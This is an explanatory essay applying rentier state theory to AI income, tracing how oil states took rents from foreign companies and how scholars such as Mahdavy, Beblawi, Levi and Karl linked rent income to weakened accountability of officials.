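# Rentier state theory and government officials funded by AI income

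## Rents, taxes and the two questions about control

Rentier state theory, from political science, concerns governments that live on income from natural resources, above all oil. It holds that these governments need their citizens less than governments that live on taxes do, and so have less reason to answer to them. Scholars of the Middle East developed the theory from the 1970s onwards, when many oil-producing states took over their oil industries from foreign companies. In 2025, writers on artificial intelligence (AI) applied the same reasoning to income from AI, calling it the intelligence curse.

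When rentier state theory is applied to oil, it can assume that the state owns the resource, as it does in Saudi Arabia and Kuwait. That assumption does not hold for AI, because private companies own the leading models and most of the chips and data centres that run them. Officials, meaning the rulers, ministers, senior civil servants and security chiefs who direct a state, might therefore stop needing their citizens' taxes even though the new income belongs to somebody else.

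### Economic rent and how a state collects it

Economic rent is income from an asset beyond what is needed to keep it in use. A barrel of oil might cost 10 dollars to produce, including wages, equipment and a normal profit, which is just enough to keep investors from moving their money elsewhere. If the barrel sells for 80 dollars, the other 70 are rent, because the producer would have pumped the oil without them. At a price of 30 dollars, the rent would be 20. In *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, the Egyptian economist Beblawi (1987) quotes Adam Smith's observation that high wages and profits cause high prices, whereas high rent is an effect of high prices.

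The same calculation applies to a data centre. When an AI model earns far more than the cost of its chips, electricity and staff plus a normal profit, the surplus is an AI rent. Competition between developers can shrink this rent by lowering prices.

A state can take some or all of the 70 dollars by taxing it, charging a royalty or owning the producer. A tax on rent takes a percentage of what remains after costs, so a rate of 50 per cent brings in 35 dollars and a rate of 100 per cent would, in theory, bring in everything. Governments stay well below that. *Cash Flow Analysis of Fiscal Regimes for Extractive Industries* (Benninger, Devlin and colleagues, 2024), a working paper of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), gives as one reason that the government may not see all of a company's costs, so the true rent may be smaller than it appears. A tax that took all the apparent rent could then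 leave the company with less than a normal profit, and the oil would stay in the ground. Most countries also apply their ordinary company income tax to oil. That tax targets rent less precisely, because it also falls on normal profit and because a company can shrink its taxable income by borrowing from its parent and deducting the interest.

A royalty is a charge on production, usually a percentage of the sale price. A royalty of 50 per cent on our barrel brings in 40 dollars. The state receives money from the first day of production and does not have to audit the producer's costs. But a royalty can stop production when the price falls. At 15 dollars, the barrel still yields 5 dollars of rent, but the royalty takes 7.50 and leaves the producer with 7.50 to meet costs of 10. The producer stops pumping and the state gets nothing. A 50 per cent tax on the rent would have taken 2.50, and the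 producer could have kept pumping.

A state can also collect rent through ownership. If it owns the whole producer, it pays the 10 dollars, sells the barrel and keeps the 70. If it owns half, it pays 5 dollars, receives 40 and keeps 35, the same amount that the 50 per cent tax on rent brought in. The amounts match because, as Benninger and colleagues point out, a pure rent tax, under which the state refunds its percentage of any loss in a bad year, is economically equivalent to a shareholding that the state has paid for in full. Some governments ask for shares without paying for them, but these are seldom free, since the state must often lower its other charges in return.

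Economists use the term "government take" for the share of a project's profits that reaches the government by all these routes. Two governments with the same take may have very different powers over the oilfield. A government that taxes the field receives money, while one that holds shares may receive money and also have a say in how fast to pump and whom to employ. Much of the argument about AI depends on that difference.

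### Rentier states and the political resource curse

The Iranian economist Hossein Mahdavy gave the term "rentier state" its present meaning in 1970. Ross (2013) reports in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* that Mahdavy meant a state that receives substantial rents from foreign individuals, companies or governments. Beblawi narrowed the definition with four conditions. Rents must predominate in the economy and come from abroad. Only a few people may take part in producing them, while the majority only distribute or spend them. The government must be the main recipient.

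The Arab oil states of the 1980s met all four conditions. Oil supplied more than 90 per cent of their budget revenue and at least 95 per cent of their exports, but employed no more than 2 to 3 per cent of the labour force. Other countries often depend less on natural resources. The IMF's *Fiscal Regimes for Extractive Industries* (2012) reports that oil, gas and mining contribute over half of government revenue in many petroleum-rich countries and over a fifth in mining countries. Beblawi concedes that the exact point at which an economy becomes a rentier economy is a matter of judgment.

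His second condition, that the rent must come from abroad, makes the theory hard to apply to AI. An American AI company earns much of its income from American customers, and on Beblawi's definition even a large amount of such rent does not make a rentier state. His reason is that domestic rent needs a strong productive sector to pay it, so a state living on that rent still depends on a working population. If AI did most of the work, this reason would be much weaker, though the customers would still need an income from somewhere. A looser definition avoids the problem by counting any state that draws much of its revenue from rents, foreign or domestic, and little from taxing its citizens' work and spending.

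Beblawi argued that the source of a state's money matters to politics because people who pay virtually no taxes are "far less demanding in terms of political participation". He described an oil state's budget as a one-sided document, a promise to spend with almost no tax on the population to match it. The slogan "no taxation without representation" then works in reverse, and a ruler who asks for no tax faces fewer demands for a parliament.

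That claim is one of several grouped under the "resource curse", which Ross defines broadly as the perverse effects of a country's natural resource wealth on its economic, social or political well-being. The political resource curse is the claim that resource income makes governments less democratic or less accountable. The economic resource curse is the separate claim that resources slow growth. It became prominent among economists after a 1995 working paper by Jeffrey Sachs and Andrew Warner, which found that countries more dependent on natural resource exports in 1970 grew more slowly between 1971 and 1989.

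Mahdavy and Beblawi argued that rents free a government from the need to tax, that an untaxed public cannot hold it to account, and that an unaccountable government spends the money badly. The political claim about accountability and the economic claim about spending could each be true without the other. A country can grow rich under rulers whom nobody can remove, so the prospect that AI would make a country much richer does not answer the political worry.

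### Receiving income and holding control

Outside the resource states, most governments raise the bulk of their revenue by taxing people's work and spending. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that can do nearly all economically valuable work, would let employers pay for AI instead of workers, so income would move from workers to the owners of models, chips and data centres. Governments can collect little tax from people without wages, so a state that wanted to maintain its revenue would have to draw on AI rents.

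Three groups might come to control that income: officials, capital owners and AI developers. Capital owners hold shares in the firms that earn the rents, or lend to those firms. AI developers are the firms that build the leading models and the managers who run them. One person can belong to more than one group. The founder of an AI company, for example, may manage it and also hold a large block of its votes. In the Gulf states that Beblawi described, some ministers ran private businesses under the names of their sons or brothers.

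Controlling income means more than receiving it. The economist Oliver Hart (2017), in his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, explains the difference with the example of a power station that opens next to a coal mine and signs a long-term contract for coal. Ten years later, the coal's ash content turns out to matter, but the contract doesn't mention ash. High-ash coal is cheaper for the mine to dig but more expensive for the power station to burn. The mine's owner may still supply it, and can demand a high price for switching to cleaner coal. Hart calls the right to decide what a contract leaves open "residual control", and he holds that ownership consists of this right. The law limits this right too. According to *An Economist's Perspective on the Theory of the Firm*, an owner may use an asset in any way "not inconsistent with a prior contract, custom, or any law".

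A retired teacher whose pension fund holds shares in an AI developer is a capital owner, and she receives a small part of the AI rents every month. But she makes none of the decisions, because the fund's managers vote its shares and the developer's managers choose which models to train and which customers to serve. Millions of pensioners could together receive a large part of the income from AI and have no more say over the technology than she does.

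Her income is also less secure than it looks. Hart observes that an investor with a claim on profits but no control has to worry that the manager will pay herself a large salary, or reinvest the profits and never pay a dividend. Lenders also have no say while the payments arrive, but they can gain control if the borrower misses one.

Buying a firm does not always bring control of it. Hart notes that the power station gains little by buying the coal mine if the mine's manager is indispensable, because she can still demand a huge pay rise before she agrees to change the coal. A government that bought an AI developer and could not run it without the existing staff would face the same demand.

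Officials have a power that the other two groups lack. They make and enforce the law, and residual control extends only to what the law leaves open. Without owning any shares, they can forbid a use of AI, require a licence for it or raise the tax on it. The extent of this power depends on whether they can enforce their decisions. Hart's theory gives limited help on that question because it describes bargains between parties under settled property law, while a state and the owners of AI could be in conflict over the property law itself.

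### Two questions, four outcomes

The first question is whether officials who live on AI rents would escape citizens' control. The second is whether officials or private owners would keep those rents. Beblawi briefly addressed the second. He wrote that the few who control a country's external rent might use their economic power to seize political power too, or that the political elite might take the rent from them. This was settled in the Arab states of his time because the oil money already went to the government, but it remains open for AI.

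The answers can combine in any way, and oil supplies an example of each combination.

| | The state keeps most of the rents | Private owners keep most of the rents |
|---|---|---|
| **Officials answer to citizens** | Oil: Norway, where an elected government taxes oil heavily and owns much of the industry. AI: voters decide how the state spends its AI rents. | Oil: the United States, where voters choose the government and much of the oil is in private hands. AI: elected officials tax AI firms lightly. |
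| **Officials are free of citizens** | Oil: the Arab oil states of the 1980s. AI: officials live on AI rents and need no other taxpayers. | Oil: autocracies in which foreign companies took most of the rents before the nationalisations of the 1970s. AI: officials need few taxpayers but depend on AI firms. |

In the bottom right-hand corner, private owners keep most of the rents, but the small part that reaches the government can be enough to support its officials. A government that gets only 10 of the 70 dollars on each barrel can still pay its army and civil servants if there are many barrels and few people. Its officials have little need of taxpayers, but they do need the company, which may ask for something in return. Other officials in that corner may owe their freedom to something that predates oil, such as a loyal army or a ruling family.

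In the top left-hand corner, the state has the money and citizens still control the state. They can't do this by refusing to pay taxes, so they must rely on elections, courts and a free press. Rentier state theory gives reason to doubt that these keep working when the government no longer needs taxpayers.

Countries can also move between the corners, and a change in one answer may change the other. Ross, describing his work with Jørgen Juel Andersen, says that oil became a strong obstacle to democracy only in the late 1970s, after most oil-rich developing countries had nationalised their industries and captured most of the rents. If they are right, who keeps the income affects how far officials can escape their citizens' control.

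## How oil governments took the rents from foreign companies, 1901 to 1980

Most of the states that later depended on oil revenue began with little control over their oil. In the first half of the twentieth century they granted concessions, contracts under which a foreign company could search a huge area for decades and sell whatever oil it found. William Knox D'Arcy, a British investor, obtained one from the Persian government in 1901. UNIDO, the United Nations industrial development agency, reports that until 1957 the companies effectively controlled the entire business. The state received a set royalty on each ton.

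Saudi Arabia granted its first concession in 1933, to Standard Oil of California. *Pushing One's Luck* (Brunnschweiler and Poelhekke, 2021), a study of oil ownership in 68 countries, reports that the company agreed to pay a fixed royalty in British shillings, with a guarantee in gold. The guarantee protected the king if the shilling lost value, but the company paid the same sum per ton when the price of oil rose and kept the whole increase.

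Saudi oil was very cheap to produce. Mahdavi (2014), in *Why do leaders nationalize the oil industry?*, puts the cost at 23 cents a barrel, compared with 1.01 dollars in the United States. Between 1938 and 1951 the Saudi government collected an average of 3.16 dollars a ton, or about 43 cents a barrel. Iran, formerly called Persia, collected 41 cents a ton, or about 6 cents a barrel.

Seven companies, five of them American, dominated the oil trade. They owned the local firms that pumped the oil and controlled the shipping and marketing of almost all the world's petroleum. Andersen and Ross (2014) explain in *The Big Oil Change* that this helped the companies keep most of the rents, because a company that sells oil to itself can choose the price. If a barrel costs 1 dollar to produce and is worth 3 dollars at the port, the producing branch can sell it to the company's own refinery for 2 dollars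 and report a profit of 1 dollar. The other dollar of profit appears abroad, where the oil state cannot tax it.

In the 1940s governments began to ask for a share of profits instead of a fixed sum per ton. Venezuela was the first to obtain an equal split. The Saudi government asked Aramco, the American consortium that now held its concession, whether it could have the income tax that Aramco was paying to the United States. On 30 December 1950 they agreed on a Saudi tax that would raise the government's share to half, and part of the cost fell on the US Treasury. But an equal split gave a government only half of the profit that the company recorded. In the example above, that is 50 cents, a quarter of the real profit of 2 dollars.

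### Iran's nationalisation and the coup of 1953

The Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, now BP, owned Iran's oil, and the British government held a majority of the company's shares. In 1949 the company offered Iran a modestly higher royalty. Hossein Makki, an opposition member of parliament, pointed out that the new terms would bring Iran seven shillings a ton, while Iraq was negotiating for eighteen and Venezuela was receiving about thirty. Parliament rejected the offer. The British told the prime minister that the offer was final and ruled out sharing profits equally.

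Mahdavi calculates that between 1943 and 1951 Iran received 27 per cent of the revenue from its oil and Saudi Arabia 62 per cent. The Saudi figure compares the government's receipts with those of the foreign government or company. This is a different measure from the equal split, which dates only from the end of 1950, so the figure can be above half. But the gap between the two countries is large, and Iranian politicians knew that their neighbours were doing better.

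Ali Razmara, Iran's prime minister in early 1951, opposed nationalisation. A member of an extremist group assassinated him on 7 March. Thirteen days later parliament passed a nationalisation bill sponsored by Mohammad Mossadegh, who soon became prime minister. The state set up the National Iranian Oil Company to take over the fields.

Britain sent warships and enforced an embargo on Iran's oil exports. After two years of sanctions and failed negotiations, the American and British intelligence services organised a coup that removed Mossadegh and restored the power of the shah, Mohammad Reza Pahlavi. In 1954 the shah handed the industry to a consortium of American, British and French companies. The companies paid Iran half of the profits, the share that Britain had earlier refused, but they were running the oilfields again. Brunnschweiler and Poelhekke report that Iran's failure discouraged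 the government of neighbouring Iraq from trying the same thing.

### The obsolescing bargain

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the American economist Raymond Vernon argued that an agreement between a foreign investor and a government tends to shift in the government's favour over time, which he called the obsolescing bargain. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) describes how this happens. At first the company can invest elsewhere and has skills that the government lacks, so it gets good terms. Once it has invested, it cannot move its assets. Local people also learn the business, and the government sees how much profit is leaving the country. The government then asks for more, and may eventually take everything.

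A hypothetical oilfield shows how much money a government can take from a foreign company. The company has a one in two chance of finding 100 million barrels of oil under a stretch of desert. Exploring the site and building the wells and pipeline would cost $600 million, including a normal profit for the years of waiting. If the oil is there, it will cost $4 a barrel to pump and sell for $30.

Before drilling, the company needs terms under which its successes pay for its failures. Since half of such ventures earn nothing, a successful one must bring in 1.2 billion dollars, twice the investment, or 12 dollars a barrel. With the 4 dollars for pumping, the company needs 16 of the 30 dollars, which leaves at most 14 for the government. If another country with equally good prospects is asking for less, the government will have to settle for less too.

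Once the company strikes oil, it has already spent the 600 million dollars and cannot get the money back by leaving. It will keep pumping for anything above 4 dollars a barrel, because a closed field would earn nothing. The government can now demand almost 26 dollars a barrel instead of 14, which raises its income over the life of the field from 1.4 billion dollars to almost 2.6 billion. Its share of the money left after pumping costs rises from 54 per cent to nearly 100.

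The 12 dollars that the company loses are economic rent only after it has drilled the wells. It does not need the money to keep them running, but it would never have drilled without the prospect of earning it. The next company to consider drilling in that country will take this loss into account.

Even after a company has sunk its money, a government gains from expelling it only if it can sell enough of the oil, as Iran discovered. If the government in our example expels the company and can sell only a tenth of the oil, it earns 260 million dollars instead of the 1.4 billion it would have earned under the contract. It must sell about 54 per cent of the oil to match the contract. The unsold oil stays in the ground and may be worth something later, but a government with soldiers and teachers to pay may not be able to wait.

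A higher oil price also increases what a government gains from a takeover. If the price rises to 80 dollars a barrel while the contract still gives the government 14, a takeover would add 62 dollars a barrel to the government's income, compared with 12 dollars at the old price. *Determinants of Expropriation in the Oil Sector* (Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin, 2011) studied nationalisations between 1960 and 2006 and found them more likely when oil prices were high and political institutions weak. In the paper's model, governments nationalise at high prices even though this is inefficient.

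Outside natural resources, the evidence for Vernon's argument is much weaker. Eden and colleagues review studies in which manufacturers, particularly in high technology, kept their bargaining power. A factory is usually smaller and easier to move than an oilfield, and its owner's knowledge is harder to copy. A government that wants the owner's next product or technology also has a reason to keep the owner content. In Mexico, foreign carmakers were weakest before they entered, when they wanted access to the market, and grew stronger as local suppliers came to depend on them.

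Even mining companies could protect themselves. Chile nationalised the copper mines of two American firms, Kennecott and Anaconda, in 1971. Kennecott had built alliances in Chile and abroad and recovered nearly the full value of its investment, while Anaconda had no allies in Chile and recovered nothing. More recently, Sauvant and Wells argue in *Obsolescence of the Obsolescing Bargain* that international investment agreements now allow investors to refuse renegotiation, so a government has to get its first contract right.

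### From OPEC to the purchase of Aramco

In September 1960 Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela founded the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC), after the companies cut the official price on which they calculated their payments to governments. OPEC had little visible effect for several years. The concessions stayed in force, although some governments obtained better terms or set up national oil companies that had little to do.

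Army officers led by Muammar Qaddafi took power in Libya in 1969, and in 1970 they demanded a higher price for the country's oil. They threatened to cut the production of companies that refused and to withdraw their concessions. They pressed hardest on Occidental, an American company with no other large source of oil for its European customers. Occidental gave way, the other companies in Libya followed, and the governments of the Gulf soon asked for better terms too. But companies responded by drilling less in Libya. Brunnschweiler and Poelhekke report that they had 55 drilling rigs at work there before the revolution and only 7 by 1972.

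Governments next asked for ownership. The companies accepted this, sometimes grudgingly, because they feared full nationalisation and had no other oil ready to replace what they would lose. Under a 1972 agreement, Saudi Arabia was to buy 25 per cent of Aramco in 1973 and a little more each year until it reached 51 per cent in 1983. It would receive a matching share of the oil. Iraq went further that year and nationalised the Iraq Petroleum Company, a consortium of Western firms.

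In October 1973, during the Arab-Israeli war, Arab producers cut their output and stopped selling oil to the United States. The price roughly quadrupled within a few months. Saudi Arabia abandoned the slow timetable and acquired 60 per cent of Aramco in June 1974. The two sides agreed on a complete transfer in 1976, and the kingdom finished buying the company's assets in 1980. It took control of the world's largest oil business by negotiation and purchase, and for most of that time the American companies still played a large part in running it.

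Nationalisations worldwide peaked between 1973 and 1976. By the end of the decade almost every oil exporter in the developing world had taken over the assets of foreign companies. Governments that preferred not to nationalise also won better terms, because the companies feared losing their assets. Democracies wanted more control too. From 1974 Norway required its new state company, Statoil, to hold at least half of each new oil venture.

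Andersen and Ross cite an estimate by the oil economist Bernard Mommer that governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974. They attribute the rise to expropriation, but higher oil prices must also have contributed. A company that kept 20 cents on every barrel would have 20 per cent of the profit when a barrel yielded 1 dollar of profit, and 2 per cent when it yielded 10. The companies' share could therefore fall to 2 per cent without their losing all their earlier profits. Governments took nearly all of the increase in profit, which they could not have done under a royalty fixed per ton.

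### Why governments won in the 1970s

The buyers had fewer alternatives than in 1951. When Iranian oil disappeared from the market, the big companies replaced it by pumping more in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Iraq. Twenty years later demand had grown faster than new discoveries, and the countries making demands supplied much more of the world's oil. According to Clark, eight producers in the Middle East and Africa, including Iran, Saudi Arabia and Libya, accounted for 24 per cent of world production in 1960 and 39 per cent in 1970. American output had also grown, but it fell far short of American consumption.

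Iran was also alone when it nationalised in 1951. Mahdavi's 2014 article studied 62 oil-producing countries from 1945 to 2005 and found that a country was more likely to nationalise when others had done so in the previous year. He suggests that the first countries to act reduced the risk of retaliation for those that followed. Governments may also simply have copied one another, or all responded to the same events, though his calculations do allow for the price of oil. He estimates that the jump in the oil price between 1973 and 1974 raised the probability that Qatar would nationalise from 35 to 62 per cent.

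In the late 1960s, the United States, Britain and France sharply reduced their use of force to protect companies abroad. Paltseva, Toews and Troya-Martinez (2026), in *The Geoeconomics of Contract Enforcement*, tested whether this changed the bargain between oil companies and host governments. They collected data on 7,450 oil and gas fields that began production between 1960 and 1999, and measured how many years each field took to reach a fixed share of its lifetime output. They compared fields from before and after the change, fields in countries with weak and strong institutions, and fields run by companies from these three countries and from other rich countries.

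After the late 1960s, American, British and French companies delayed production by an average of three years in countries with weak institutions, but not in countries with strong ones. Companies from other rich countries, which had never been able to count on a navy to protect them, had delayed production all along.

Foreign companies protected themselves by pumping oil slowly and promising larger payments later, which gave governments a reason not to expel them right away. Paltseva and colleagues estimate that these delays cost each country more than 1 billion dollars a year in revenue. But governments' share of the rents also rose by about 20 percentage points, which left them better off overall.

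This increase is much smaller than Mommer's, largely because the data include only fields in which a multinational company still had a stake and leave out those the state had taken over entirely.

The comparison between nationalities is the most persuasive part of the study, because a general rise in hostility to foreign companies would have affected Italian and Japanese firms too. Hostility directed specifically at American, British and French companies could still have produced the same result. Paltseva and colleagues therefore looked at several countries where American military power returned through troop deployments after the Iranian revolution of 1979. In those countries, the delays became shorter and the governments' share of the rents fell.

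### Weak leaders and the decision to take over

Market conditions explain why so many governments nationalised in the same few years, but not why some governments waited or why others took ownership and left foreign companies running the wells. In the 2020 book *Power Grab*, Mahdavi tries to explain these differences by looking at the ruler's position.

The chapter *Defining and Measuring Operational Nationalization* distinguishes owning an oil company from running one. A state may set up a company that holds shares and collects money while private firms decide how much to pump. Nationalisation is operational only when the state company controls production. The chapter traces this through the oil history of 187 countries over 116 years, although only 70 of them were major producers.

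Mahdavi argues that rulers go through two steps in deciding whether to take over oil production. First, they learn that another country has a better contract and conclude that their own is unfair. Their decision then depends on how long they expect to remain in power. A ruler who takes over production can pump more oil immediately and use the money to reward supporters and pay the army. The country may earn less later, because a state company under pressure for cash tends to neglect exploration and new equipment.

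Suppose a contract brings in 140 million dollars a year. A takeover would bring in 260 million a year for three years, then only 100 million a year as the neglected wells declined. A ruler who expects to fall within three years would get 780 million dollars from a takeover and 420 million from the contract, so he takes over. One who expects to rule for twenty years would get 2.48 billion from a takeover and 2.8 billion from the contract, so he keeps the contract. The two choices bring in the same total over twelve years. The money from a takeover may also keep the insecure ruler in power longer than he expected. Mahdavi finds that leaders who nationalise operations tend to survive longer, so those who begin weak become stronger, while secure leaders who leave the money with the companies give up that advantage. He called the decision to nationalise "a gamble" in an interview with Drake, a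 writer for his university.

Mahdavi tested the argument in the chapter *Why Nationalize?*, which combines the historical data with structured interviews of oil experts. Nobody can observe how insecure a ruler feels, so he used the age of the regime as a substitute. In a 2021 roundtable review of the book, the political scientist John Duffield pointed out that by this measure the shah of Iran, whom Mahdavi presents as insecure in the early 1970s, should have felt fairly safe. Duffield added that Iraq had a series of unstable governments before 1968, yet it was the more stable Baathist regime that took over production.

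Another reviewer, Bauerle Danzman, questioned in *Book Review Roundtable* whether weak rulers wanted to nationalise at all. If an oil company agrees to pay one ruler a higher royalty, other governments will hear of it and ask for the same. The company may still agree if the ruler is likely to stay, because it will have to deal with him for years. If he may be gone next year, it can refuse and wait, which leaves him to choose between a bad contract and a takeover. On this argument, weak rulers nationalise because they cannot renegotiate, while strong rulers get their money without needing to.

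Both accounts predict that weak rulers nationalise more often, so counting nationalisations cannot show which is right, but the record of negotiations can help. In 1973 the shah took over production only after the companies refused to improve his contract, and Iran had met a similar refusal before nationalising in 1951. Both cases fit Bauerle Danzman's account better than a simple preference for quick money. However, two cases from one country are weak evidence, and a ruler who wants money quickly might also make demands that he expects the company to reject.

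A ruler with a weak hold on office could be the most likely to seize the foreign companies' oilfields, provided he could run them and sell the oil.

### What the companies kept

By the end of the 1970s, after the OPEC takeovers, states owned about 85 per cent of the world's oil production capacity, according to *Governments in the oil business* (2010). That figure includes the Communist countries. The foreign companies still had the tankers, refineries and customers, and much of the technology. Brunnschweiler and Poelhekke argue that outright nationalisations were rare in the early 1970s because the producing countries needed the companies' distribution networks.

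The shah's experience in 1973 shows the importance of those networks. Iran controlled its production, but according to Duffield the big oil companies effectively blocked it from selling oil on the open market. Iran's income rose at first, then became unstable, which in Mahdavi's view contributed to the fall of the monarchy in 1979. Iraq, which had nationalised in 1972, avoided this trouble, and Duffield complains that the theory does not explain why.

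Many governments therefore kept the companies on under new contracts. In a typical service contract, residual control of the field passes to the government, and the foreign firm develops the field for a fixed fee with no control over the oil. In a production-sharing agreement, which Indonesia introduced in 1967, the firm takes part of the oil as payment and often has a substantial role in managing the field, so the two sides can still share much of the residual control.

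The foreign companies were also better at finding oil. Brunnschweiler and Poelhekke found that countries made more giant discoveries when majority foreign ownership was legal than when domestic firms held the controlling share. They do not claim that ownership caused the difference, and a country might change its law because it expects to find oil. But a government that had taken over its existing fields still needed somebody to find new ones. By 2008, partnerships between domestic and foreign firms were the most common arrangement in their data.

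Ownership also created a new group of powerful managers at home. Angola's national oil company, Sonangol, grew into what Mahdavi calls "a state within a state". Erika Weinthal, another of the reviewers, notes that corruption inside a national oil company can keep the country's rulers from learning how much the company earns.

The takeovers gave many rulers control as well as money. Under the concessions, rulers collected royalties and taxes from a foreign firm that hired its own staff and chose its own suppliers. Andersen and Ross report that after the takeovers governments could sell the oil themselves, and that many rulers used their national companies to control who received jobs and contracts and to keep the transactions secret.

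## The theory of the rentier state, 1970 to 1997

When Hossein Mahdavy published his essay on rentier states in 1970, foreign companies still ran Iran's oilfields and paid the government about half the profits. He argued that even this share had changed Iran. He placed the turning point for the Middle East between about 1950 and 1956, when equal profit splits spread through the region.

The oil industry had little connection with the rest of Iran's economy. Its output could double without Iranian farms and workshops producing anything more, and the government could pay for soldiers, roads and salaries without raising a tax. Mahdavy rejected the view that royalties merely compensated a country for using up its oil, because he thought governments and companies earned more than that by holding monopolies and fixing prices. He worried that imported prosperity would reduce the discontent that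 economic failure causes elsewhere, and that rulers would use the money to preserve the existing order.

His definition covered oil revenue as well as the tolls that ships paid to use the Suez Canal and the fees that companies paid to run pipelines across a country. Because it included payments from foreign governments, it would also make foreign aid a rent. Foreign payers may want something in return, such as a military base, but they do not seek representation in parliament.

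### How the money reached citizens

Beblawi, writing after the price rises of the 1970s, was more interested in how the Arab oil states spent their income. In the early 1950s Sheikh Abdullah al-Salim of Kuwait began buying land from prominent families at prices that had little to do with its market value. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates later did the same. Most citizens who wanted a government job could get one. The law required foreign companies to sell through local agents, and a foreigner who wanted to practise a trade needed a citizen sponsor, or kafil, to lend his name for a share of the proceeds. When Kuwait reserved shares in new companies for its citizens, those who did not want them sold their rights to others, with their citizenship certificates as proof.

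Beblawi describes the result as a pyramid with the government at the top, in which people at each lower level live on money from the level above. Citizens therefore risked losing income if they opposed the government, and they had little tax to complain about.

He also thought that rents created a "rentier mentality", in which people no longer connected income with work, but he supported this only with anecdotes. A simpler explanation is that a Kuwaiti who took an undemanding office job, or sold share rights that had cost him nothing, was responding sensibly to what the state offered.

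Foreigners did much of the productive work and had no political rights. As oil income grew in the 1970s, politicians on both the left and the right wanted to restrict foreigners' benefits further. Every new citizen would have reduced the other citizens' share.

Giacomo Luciani, who edited the 1987 volume *The Rentier State* with Beblawi, divided states into two types by their main function. Production states tax a domestic economy, while allocation states distribute income that comes mainly from abroad. He counted a state as an allocation state if about 40 per cent or more of its revenue came from oil or other foreign sources and its spending was a large part of the economy. A production state needs an economic policy because it loses revenue when its farms and factories decline, but Luciani later wrote that an allocation state needs only a policy for spending.

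Luciani expected citizens to behave differently too. Someone in an allocation state who thinks he receives too little can join others in demanding a new government, or he can ask a cousin in the ministry for a better job. He takes less risk by asking the cousin, and he keeps the whole benefit. If most people reason this way, an opposition will find few recruits.

Arab states with little oil also lived partly on foreign money. Beblawi estimates that oil, foreign aid, tourism, the Suez Canal and the wages Egyptians abroad sent home made up about 45 per cent of Egypt's gross domestic product. Adeel Malik, in *Rethinking the Rentier Curse*, likewise thinks that scholars have overstated the role of oil. He counts aid, remittances and the profits from government manipulation of the economy as rents too.

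Unlike canal tolls, the wages went first to the workers. An Egyptian in Kuwait could leave his savings there if the government at home tried to tax them. Governments responded by offering tax exemptions and other incentives to workers and foreign banks. "They are willing to appeal and not to impose," Beblawi wrote. His main argument therefore depends on the rents reaching the state directly, because officials have to offer incentives to private people who receive the money first and can keep it elsewhere.

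### Taxation as a bargain

Rentier state theory assumes that taxation gives citizens power. The sociologist Charles Tilly described the history behind this assumption in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985). European rulers took money for war from their subjects, who often resisted. Where resistance was strong, rulers conceded guarantees of rights, courts of appeal and representative assemblies. Tilly added that many newer states got their weapons from abroad, sometimes in exchange for commodities, so their rulers could build strong armies without making these concessions.

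The political scientist Margaret Levi explained in *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988) why a ruler might prefer concessions to force. She assumed that rulers want as much revenue as they can get, but that collecting it is expensive. Suppose soldiers and inspectors can extract 100 from unwilling taxpayers but cost 40 to employ, leaving the ruler with 60. If the taxpayers agree to pay 80 in return for a say in how he spends the money, and collection then costs only 5, he keeps 75 and they save 20. The agreement lasts only while taxpayers believe that the ruler will keep his word and that their neighbours are paying too. Levi called such payment "quasi-voluntary compliance" because people choose to pay, but those who cheat still face punishment.

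A ruler with another 1,000 from oil could make the same agreement. But he would share control of the whole budget to get 75, so he may prefer not to tax people.

In *A Note on Taxation, Development, and Representative Government* (1985), Robert Bates and Da-Hsiang Donald Lien showed why rulers give the most say to people who can move or hide their wealth. For example, a king taxes landowners and merchants at 10 per cent, and each group has wealth of 1,000. He is choosing between a war for territory, which the landowners favour, and a war to protect shipping, which the merchants favour. The landowners cannot move their land, so they pay 100 in either case. If he fights for territory, the merchants will move or conceal 600 of their wealth, and their tax will fall from 100 to 40. The king therefore collects 60 more by protecting shipping.

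On this account, taxation gives influence to those who can withhold the most revenue, who may be a few merchants rather than the public. In many countries peasants paid heavy taxes for centuries without gaining a vote. In Vernon's obsolescing bargain, an oil company can withhold its money before it invests, as merchants can, but loses that power once the money is in wells and pipelines that, like a landowner's land, cannot be moved.

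### Karl on oil and the machinery of government

Terry Lynn Karl, in *The Paradox of Plenty* (1997), asked why oil exporters had benefited so little from so much money. The revenues of OPEC governments rose elevenfold between 1970 and 1974. Yet within two decades, by her account, every major oil producer in the developing world except Indonesia and the thinly populated Arab states had suffered serious disorder in its bureaucracy and political regime, even though these countries had little in common apart from oil. Iran had undergone a revolution, and Nigeria had alternated between military and civilian rule.

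Karl looked for the cause in how states collect money. To tax incomes, a government needs registers of people and firms, trained inspectors, and courts to settle disputes. A government funded by oil can manage without most of these, but if it never builds them, it has no other source of revenue to turn to when the oil price drops. She compared the oil exporters with sixteenth-century Spain, where gold and silver from the Americas paid for the crown's ambitions while its other sources of revenue declined.

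Officials in Karl's account are much less free than those in Beblawi's. They can ignore taxpayers, but their spending creates groups that depend on it, such as contractors, subsidised firms and public employees, and these groups resist any change. Officials may know that the country is heading for trouble but be unable to fix it without losing the support they need to stay in office.

Differences in population may explain part of the disagreement. Ten billion dollars a year comes to $10,000 per citizen in a country of one million and $200 in a country of fifty million. Beblawi drew many of his examples from Kuwait, where the government could afford to satisfy nearly everyone, unlike the governments of the more populous Iran and Nigeria.

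Karl makes an exception for countries that, like Norway, built a capable state before they began to export their main commodity. The United States and other rich countries that might come to depend on AI rents also have working tax offices and courts. This gives them some protection, though a tax office can decay if the government stops relying on it.

### Does oil money remove the reason to build schools?

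Some writers take the theory further and conclude that governments living on rents have no reason to invest in their people. *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 series of essays on AI, says, "Building better schools doesn't earn them more money." A small calculation shows that this conclusion does not follow from oil income alone.

Suppose it costs a state 10 to educate a child, and the education raises the child's later output by 40. With a tax rate of 30 per cent, the state collects 12 and gains 2. The gain is the same whether the state receives nothing from oil or 1,000. A government that only wants more money will therefore pay for the education in both cases. Oil income may even make this easier, because the 10 is due now, the 12 arrives years later, and a poor government may be unable to borrow.

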